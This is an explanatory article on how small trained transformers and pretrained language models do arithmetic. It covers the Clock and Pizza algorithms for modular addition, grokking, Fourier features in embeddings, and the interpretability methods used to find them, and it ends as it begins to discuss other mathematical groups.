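# Arithmetic in Small Trained Transformers and in Pretrained Language Models

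## Two kinds of addition and how researchers look inside a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the computation inside it. Arithmetic is one of their standard test cases because every sum has one right answer and they can run the network on all the sums in a range. Some of them study toy models, which are small networks trained from scratch only on arithmetic. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that one such network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. Others study pretrained language models, which learn arithmetic while training on general text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that these models use a much less tidy method, in which a large collection of narrow rules each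 contribute a little to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues considered it unclear whether the mechanism in the small network explains how a large language model adds. The question is hard partly because the two kinds of network usually do different kinds of addition.

### Modular and ordinary addition

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With the modulus 113, which Nanda and colleagues used, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. A clock face works the same way with modulus 12. Ordinary addition, the kind taught in school, keeps the whole sum, so 15 + 93 gives 108.

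In addition modulo 113, the numbers form a circle in which 112 is next to 0. A sum above 112 wraps around, and no number is large or small in a way that affects the answer. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap. In 15 + 93 = 108, the last digit can be found by addition modulo 10 (5 + 3 = 8), but 8, 18 and 208 also end in 8, so choosing 108 requires some information about the size of the sum. On paper, carrying provides that information. The tens column gives 1 + 9 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 to the hundreds column. A network that adds correctly needs the same information, whether it gets it from carries or from an estimate of size.

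### One sum on its way through a transformer

Take the prompt "15 + 93 =". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, prompts of this form come out as four tokens: the two numbers, the plus sign and the equals sign. For each token the network looks up a vector, the embedding, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then adds to the stream. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

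$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}.$$

Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts the answer from the stream at the equals sign, so attention has to bring information about 15 and 93 there. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model gets the sum right if "108" has the highest score.

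All this happens in one pass through the network. The studies discussed here concern answers produced this way, with no written working. A chatbot that writes out the columns of a sum or calls a calculator runs many passes and can use intermediate results from earlier passes, so a finding about a single pass covers only one step of what it does.

How a model produces a sum such as "108" depends on whether the tokenizer makes it one token or three. If it is one token, the model must pick it from hundreds of candidates, and must learn in training how "108" relates to "109", because the token itself doesn't show its digits. With three tokens, the model chooses among only ten digits each time, but it must write the leading "1" first, and that digit depends on a carry from columns it has not yet written. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists Llama 1 and 2 as splitting numbers into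 single digits, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as splitting them into chunks of three from the left. GPT-3 used whatever chunks a text-compression procedure produced, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not.

Cutting from the left makes the place value of a chunk depend on how long the whole number is. *IGC* (2025), a proposal for building a calculator into a language model, describes this problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Singh and Strouse measured its effect on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by inserting commas, which forced the chunks to line up from the right. Accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

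Tokenization can even put modular addition inside ordinary addition. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, point out that when numbers span several three-digit tokens, each token of the answer satisfies

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. That is a modular problem plus a carry. When both operands and the sum fit into single tokens, the constraint disappears: a sum that stays below 1,000 is the same sum whether one reads it modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. Both Zhou and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues kept to single-token numbers, up to a total of 520 in GPT-2-XL (an OpenAI model with 48 layers) and up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

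### Numbers as points on circles

To place a number $n$ on a circle of period $T$, give it the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

Increasing $n$ by $T$ returns the point to the same position. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 108 therefore share one point, and the position gives the last digit. The number 15 is five tenths of a turn round the circle and 93 is three tenths. Together these turns make eight tenths, which is the position of 108, their sum. The Clock algorithm of the small networks builds on this addition of turns. With period 2, the numbers occupy only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. With a period of several hundred, nearby numbers lie close together, and the position roughly indicates size.

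A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in a model's activations that hold these two coordinates. Nobody has to guess the periods in advance. One lines up the embeddings $e(0), e(1), \dots, e(N-1)$ in numerical order and applies a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any such sequence as a sum of waves. The strength of the wave with period $T$, called its power, comes from weighting each embedding by the circle coordinates of its number and adding up:

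$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\left\|\sum_{n} \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n)\right\|^2 + \left\|\sum_{n} \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n)\right\|^2\right).$$

A wave with period $T$ has frequency $1/T$, and a spike at period $T$ is a power that stands out from the powers at neighbouring frequencies. Embeddings without periodic structure would spread their power over all frequencies. If a few frequencies hold nearly all of the power, the embeddings are sparse in the Fourier basis. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, only six of 56 distinct frequencies had more than negligible weight in the embeddings. The same analysis works on neurons or logits if one can arrange their values by number.

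However, a spike is weaker evidence than it looks. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but also in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. When they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text step by step, on identical data, the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Yet a simple classifier could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

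Their explanation is geometric. If the numbers are sorted into ten groups by last digit, the power at period 10 and its harmonics measures how far apart the groups' centres are, but not how widely each group scatters around its centre. With enough scatter in the wrong directions, the groups overlap no matter how high the spike is. Fu and colleagues criticise both Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for inferring structure from spectra. The warning is fair, but both earlier teams also removed frequencies and measured the damage, which is a different kind of evidence.

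### What the tests can show

The classifier in that comparison was a linear probe. A researcher stores activations from many prompts and trains a simple classifier on them to predict some property, such as the last digit of the first operand. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. Failed probes can also be informative. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, probes at the answer position recovered the last digits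 of the operands but could barely recover the last digit of the sum.

The logit lens requires no training and applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a provisional answer for each layer. Applied to the output of one MLP layer, or to the fixed vector of a single neuron, it shows which answers' logits that component raises or lowers. The method assumes that intermediate layers encode information the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents models for which this assumption fails, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so a meaningless readout from an early layer does not prove that the layer has done nothing.

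Ablation goes further by changing the computation. Researchers switch off a component and see what the model can no longer do. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes replacing the output with its average over many prompts as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Researchers can also ablate a frequency by filtering a particular wave out of the activations. If accuracy drops, the missing piece mattered on the prompts tested. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because networks sometimes have backup components that compensate for the loss.

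In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another prompt. For example, a researcher runs "15 + 43 =" (answer 58), stores the output of one MLP layer, then runs "15 + 93 =" and overwrites that layer's output with the stored one. If the scores shift from 108 towards 58, the layer carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of patching matters. Putting a value from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. If either of two components can produce the right answer without the other, the first test will make neither look necessary.

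The choice of prompts matters just as much. If one prompt has 43 where the other has 93, a component that tracks only last digits will have the same output in both runs, so patching it will change nothing, even if the model relies on it for every sum. Patching only a few directions, such as those of a single circle, and leaving the rest of the activation alone can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as expected through a direction that the model does not normally use.

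Once patching has picked out a circuit, a subset of components that is supposed to do the task, faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance that subset reproduces when everything else is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. It is measured for the circuit $c$ alone, for the full model $M$, and for a model with every component ablated ($\emptyset$). Their circuit for Llama 3 8B scores 0.96 on average over the four basic operations. This is not a count of correct answers: if the right number comes a close second, $NL$ is still nearly 1. The score also depends on the method of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds systematically lower values when the replacement activations come from other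 individual prompts and not from an average. And a high score does not make the circuit the only possible account. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue, ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, which several different mechanisms may fit equally well.

### Algorithm, heuristic, memorisation

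Memorisation means that the network stores a separate answer for each sum it met in training. An algorithm is a procedure that takes the same steps whatever the operands are and gives the right answer for every input in its range, as column addition does. A heuristic is a rule that responds to some pattern in the operands or the result and raises the scores of the answers that fit the pattern. An example is "if both operands are odd, favour even numbers", which applies to 15 + 93 but cannot produce 108 without other rules. Researchers disagree about whether enough heuristics acting together amount to an algorithm.

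Testing a network on sums it was not trained on can show whether it has only memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 113, so memorised answers would not help it with the other 70%. The network failed on these unseen pairs at first, then began to answer them correctly, a late jump that researchers call grokking. It is much harder to know which sums were in a pretrained model's training text, so a correct answer to 15 + 93 does little to rule out memorisation.

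### How the two settings differ

| | Toy network of Nanda and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, as studied by Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Predicting the next token of general text |
| Training data | 30% of all pairs, repeated 40,000 times | A vast mixed corpus, with no extra training on arithmetic |
| Size | One layer with 512 MLP neurons | 32 layers, eight billion parameters |
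| Number tokens | One for each number from 0 to 112 | One for each number of up to three digits |
| Regularisation | Strong weight decay | Whatever pretraining applied, across everything the model learned |

Regularisation, the last row, means any pressure during training towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not grok without regularisation, so the tidy algorithm depends partly on a training recipe chosen for one small task. In a pretrained model, the same pressure acts on weights that the model also uses for grammar, facts and code.

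Some experiments fall between the two columns. Zhou and colleagues did most of their work on a GPT-2-XL that they had fine-tuned on 80% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 260, so their model was pretrained on general text and then trained on sums as a toy model would be. Nikankin and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, because they wanted to study the mechanism that ordinary language-model training produces, and practice on sums might have added a different one.

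## A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream that holds 128 values at each position. Each prompt has three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. The input represents the 113 numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to mark 37 as between 36 and 38, so the network has to learn any order among the numbers from the training sums.

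The training set contained 30% of all pairs, or about 3,800 sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the model for 40,000 epochs, or passes through this set, and updated the weights once after each pass, using a weight decay of 1. The model soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but took around 10,000 epochs to come close to that on the other pairs.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report this kind of late jump, in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on part of a table of results, such as all divisions modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. But it barely generalised until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to fill in the rest of the table.

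The time to generalise rose quickly as the training set shrank. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network was trained on 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay helped more than any other intervention they tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. The network failed to generalise on some tables. On $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it memorised its training examples but did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

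They also plotted the output vectors of a network trained on modular addition. When they connected each number to the one 8 greater, the lines formed a ring. They did not work out how the network used the ring, and Nanda and colleagues took up that question.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues called the algorithm they found Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the Clock algorithm. Nanda writes that he didn't predict it or do anything to encourage it, and that he discovered it only by reverse engineering the weights.

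The network first gives each number an angle. The angle of $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number between 1 and 56. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and the embedding of $b$ contains the same two functions of $b$. This step is easy for a network because the embedding is a lookup table with free entries for every number, so it can store any function of $a$. As $a$ runs from 0 to 113, the point $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$ goes round the circle exactly $k$ times. The numbers 150 and 37 therefore land on the same point, and the network needs no separate step for taking the remainder.

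In the second step, attention and the MLP combine the two angles into the angle of the sum. If $\theta$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for $w_k b$, the angle of the sum is $\theta + \varphi$, and two textbook identities give its cosine and sine:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

The third step compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$:

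$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This looks like another round of multiplication, but $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each answer, so the network can store them as fixed weights. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which happens only at the right answer. Finally, the network adds up the results for several values of $k$:

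$$\text{Logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each wave.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. On the slowest wave, $k=1$, the number 100 sits at 100/113 of a turn and 50 sits at 50/113. They add up to 150/113, which is one full turn plus 37/113, the position of 37. The answer 37 scores 1, but its neighbour 38 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. To make 37 a confident answer from this wave alone, the network would have to multiply these scores by several thousand. That requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

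A faster wave gives high scores to different wrong answers. With $k=14$, the number 38 is well away from 37 on the circle, but 29 and 45, which are eight steps from the right answer, now score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113, a full turn. Since 113 is prime, every wave has a pair of near misses like this. Adding waves whose near misses fall in different places fixes this. At a distance of eight steps, the wave with $k=35$ has a value of −0.990 and cancels the high score from $k=14$. At sixteen steps both waves are high again, at 0.994 and 0.961, and the wave with $k=52$ lowers the total.

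The network of Nanda and colleagues used five waves, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have equal weight, the right answer, 37, scores 5 and 38 scores about −1.97. The closest competitors are now 21 and 53, sixteen steps away on either side, which both score about 2.6. The right answer therefore leads by about 2.4, up from less than 0.002.

These five values are not special. Relabeling every number $n$ as $14n$ modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct, and it makes no difference to a network that treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols. The wave with $k=14$ is therefore as natural for the network to use as the wave with $k=1$. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points, each run produced a different set of three or four key frequencies.

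### Where the multiplication happens

The second step requires products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, and a network built only from weighted sums cannot multiply one input by another. A transformer can do so in two places. One is attention, where a head multiplies the vector it copies from a token by its attention to that token. In this network, each head's attention to the first number is about one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. Two of the four heads multiply this attention by vectors that contain waves of the same frequency ($k=35$ in one head, $k=52$ in the other), which gives the required kind of product. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns, which cancel out and leave the waves from the embedding stronger. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads compensate.

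The other place is the MLP. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. This is not multiplication, but the bend at zero has a similar effect. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the write-up that preceded the paper, give the approximation

$$\text{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos kx + \cos ky) \approx 0.71 + 0.695(\cos kx + \cos ky) + 0.43\cos kx\cos ky,$$

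where $x$ and $y$ are the two numbers expressed as angles. The last term is the product that the algorithm needs, and the others are by-products. Each neuron yields its own mixture of the two. When the output weights add up the neurons, the by-products cancel and the products remain, in nearly the proportions that the identities require.

### The evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues had four lines of evidence, and the first is periodicity. Later parts of the network use five of the six frequencies in the embeddings. The attention patterns and neuron activations are also periodic in $a$ and $b$. If one writes the logits as combinations of waves in $a$ and waves in $b$, only 20 combinations have significant size, and all 20 belong to those five key frequencies. This fits the algorithm but doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

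The second line of evidence comes from the matrix of weights that connects the neurons to the logits, which has one row for each of the 113 answers and one column for each of the 512 neurons. If the network uses five frequencies in the way described, the matrix should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Ten directions do reproduce it, with a remainder below 0.55% of its total size.

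The directions also show what the network reads from the neurons. For the cosine at $k=14$, Nanda and colleagues found 44.6 times the product of the two numbers' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. The two coefficients could have been any numbers, but they are nearly equal, as the identity for $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ requires. For each of the ten directions, a single term for the sum, such as $44.1\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$, accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variance across pairs of numbers.

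The third line of evidence is that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only waves of one frequency and their products explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The neurons form groups by frequency, with 44 in the group for $k=14$, and each group affects the logits only through the cosine and sine of its own frequency. In effect, the network runs five small copies of the algorithm in parallel and adds their results.

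For the fourth line of evidence, they replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Swap the 433 neurons for their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
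| Keep only the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten readout directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the formula $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the last row, a formula with only five adjustable numbers replaces more than 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The formula explains 95% of their variance, and the network does better on unseen pairs with the formula than with its own logits, so the other 5% seems to be noise as far as unseen pairs are concerned. The gains are tiny in absolute terms, though, because the unaltered network already gives every right answer a probability close to 1. The loss of 5.27 is more telling, because it shows that the network does worse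 than guessing without ten of its 512 directions. Since the task has only 12,769 inputs, there is little risk that the ablation results hold only for the prompts that the researchers happened to choose.

The account is least complete in the middle of the network. Almost a sixth of the neurons fall below the 85% threshold. Nanda and Lieberum are also not sure why the network has a group of neurons that always fire and follow no particular frequency, or an embedding frequency ($k=31$) that the neurons do not use. Later researchers found variants of this middle step, such as the Pizza algorithm.

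To check whether the result depended on their one network, Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with two layers, some with the modulus 53 or 109, and others on 40% to 90% of all pairs. They report that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. In most of these, the cosine formula explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits. The exception was a network trained on 80% of the pairs, where the formula explained only 64%, although the network was more than 99.95% accurate. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay did not have sparse embeddings.

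### How the circuit forms during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the key frequencies. If it is low, the Clock circuit is enough to produce the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so this deletion will barely affect a network that relies on memorisation, but a network that relies on the Clock algorithm will fail.

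In the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high. The network is memorising and does not yet use the frequencies it will later depend on.

From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training loss and test loss are both flat. But the excluded loss rises, which means the network relies more and more on the key frequencies, even for pairs it has already memorised. The restricted loss begins to fall, and so does the sum of the squared weights. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. The network still fails on unseen pairs because the memorised part still contributes to the logits, and its contributions are wrong for any pair outside the training set.

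Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss suddenly drops, the weights shrink sharply, and the embeddings become much sparser in the Fourier basis. Nanda and colleagues call this phase cleanup. Their explanation is that the Clock circuit can now handle the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay removes the memorised answers. On this account, most of the learning takes place before test accuracy jumps.

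One can compute both measures only after training, because they depend on which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest. But they say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Why the network stops memorising

Memorisation needs more weight for every additional training pair, while the Clock algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. If weight decay favours the solution that needs less weight, the network should switch from memorising to generalising once it has enough data. Nanda and colleagues saw this when they varied the fraction of pairs used for training. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network was still only memorising after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised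 straight away. The modulus had a similar effect. Modulo 53 there are only 2,809 pairs, so memorising takes little weight, and the network did not generalise until they raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. Modulo 401 there are far more pairs, and the network generalised immediately when trained on 30% of them.

A network can learn the Clock algorithm without grokking. The networks that saw 60% or more of the pairs learned it without any late jump. Grokking occurs when there is just enough data for the network to eventually learn the general solution, but it memorises the training pairs first.

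In training without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never began to form. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not, possibly because it favours solutions that use few neurons, whereas the Clock algorithm uses many. However, the network in Power and colleagues' best-known example, division modulo 97, grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities during such runs act as a hidden form of regularisation.

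Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking mainly by the size of the weights. When they plotted loss against the total size of the weights, the curve for training data looked like an L and the curve for test data like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data and still do badly on the test data. Guided by this, they produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Their results make it unlikely that grokking is peculiar to arithmetic.

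*Why Do You Grok?* (2024), a later theoretical paper on modular addition, divides training into two stages. In the first stage, a network behaves approximately like a simpler model with fixed features. The paper proves that no such model can do well on modular addition without seeing at least a constant fraction of all the pairs, provided that it treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols. In the second stage, the network stops behaving like a fixed-feature model. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, the paper shows that solutions that fit the training data with small enough weights generalise from far fewer examples. This supports the idea that small weights and generalisation go together, although the simplified network is not a transformer.

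### Why this network was so easy to read

Much of the analysis depended on features that few other networks share. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could compute every neuron's value for all of them and arrange the values in a complete grid. Their Fourier transform over $a$ and $b$ needs such a grid, and ordinary prose has no equivalent. Mathematicians also already understand the task's structure, so a textbook identity could explain the waves that appeared.

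Weight decay helped too, by pushing weights that the network didn't need towards zero, which left five sharp frequencies and almost nothing else. It also helped that the network had no layer normalisation, an operation in most transformers that rescales the residual stream and makes the weights harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues could ignore the path that carries the residual stream around the MLP, because cutting it left accuracy unchanged. They could then treat the logits as a weighted sum of the neurons, which made the ten directions visible.

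Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and write the answer one digit at a time, which is the closest they came to ordinary arithmetic. Trained on fresh sums throughout, the model learned the six answer digits in separate abrupt steps. Trained on only 700 sums, it grokked. They used these runs to study the timing of learning and do not describe the algorithm the model learned.

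Nanda and colleagues are cautious about larger models. They note that their network solves its task with a single circuit, that larger models have larger and more numerous circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. They consider it unclear whether everything that large models do has an explanation humans can understand. They find it relatively plausible that researchers will recover fragments of a large model's behaviour and understand these by analogy with small models. They do not predict that a language model would add with the Clock algorithm. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda said that people often overrate the work and take too much interest in the algorithm itself. He saw its main value as proof that a trained network can be reverse engineered at all, on a problem where this was unusually easy.

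Millière and Buckner take the three phases as evidence against the view that large language models are giant lookup tables, since the network begins with something like a lookup table and ends with a general rule. The experiment does seem to refute the claim that transformers can only memorise. But the network's training was very unlike pretraining on general text, so the experiment cannot show whether a language model has made the same transition in its own arithmetic.

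## Other algorithms that small trained networks find

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Clock algorithm in every network that generalised under weight decay, but all of those networks were transformers with ordinary attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them, they replaced the learned attention with a constant, so that every head gave both numbers equal weight. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but they combined the numbers by a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm.

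### Averaging two points on a circle

The Clock algorithm needs products of the two numbers' coordinates, which learned attention can help to supply. A head with constant attention can only pass on a fixed mixture of the two embeddings, so the network has to work from the average of the two points. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, as before, the coordinates of this midpoint are

$$\tfrac12(\cos\theta + \cos\varphi) = \cos\tfrac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{\theta+\varphi}{2},$$

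$$\tfrac12(\sin\theta + \sin\varphi) = \cos\tfrac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{\theta+\varphi}{2}.$$

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, and the factor $\cos\frac{\theta-\varphi}{2}$ sets its distance from the centre. On a clock face with 30° for each hour, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The numbers 6 and 7 are at 180° and 210°, so their midpoint is at 195°, close to the rim. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, which also average 195°, but the factor is cos 105°, or −0.26, and the minus sign puts the midpoint on the other side of the centre, at 15°. Both midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, surrounded by two opposite slices of the disc, and these slices give the pizza algorithm its name.

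To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, and a ReLU layer computes them easily, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. For any angle $t$, the difference $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. Setting $t = \frac{\theta+\varphi}{2}$ gives an approximate cosine of the full sum, and the same operation on axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The network then compares the result with every answer $c$, as in the Clock algorithm:

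$$\text{Logit}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the Clock formula. The first factor weakens the signal when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle, and removes it when they are opposite. On a clock face, the opposite pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but their midpoints are all at the centre. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite numbers, but some pairs come close.

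Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and for certain values of $a-b$ it fell to zero. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The embeddings also contained three fainter circles with twice the frequencies of the main ones. Numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on the circle with twice its frequency. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%.

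### Telling Clock and Pizza apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two tests. The first compares how a logit changes after a small change to the embedding of $a$ with how it changes after the same change to the embedding of $b$. If the network uses only the average of the two embeddings, the effects are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing the embedding of $a$ depends on the position of $b$, so the two effects usually differ. Their average similarity is called the gradient symmetricity.

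The second test uses only the logits of the correct answers. In a Pizza network, these logits should depend on $a-b$ because of the extra factor. Distance irrelevance is how much the logits vary among pairs with the same difference, divided by how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
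| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Constant attention itself accounts for part of the high symmetricity, because the heads pass on both embeddings in equal amounts. The network's logits are better evidence. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

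Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which of the two algorithms a network learns by training networks whose attention was a blend of the constant and learned kinds. Networks with mostly constant attention learned Pizza, and the result changed sharply to Clock as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers but does little for attention, which remains a single number for each pair of positions. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock for some frequencies and Pizza for others.

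These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings. Among the transformers that reached full accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers met the criterion for circularity. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Part of the disagreement may come from the criterion, which required the four largest components of the embeddings to be almost perfect waves. A network could fail to meet it and still compute mostly with waves.

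### Operations other than addition

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set with a reversible rule for combining any two elements into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups: two of modular addition, two of the symmetries of polygons, and three of rearrangements. They wanted to know whether networks trained on related tasks learn the same solution.

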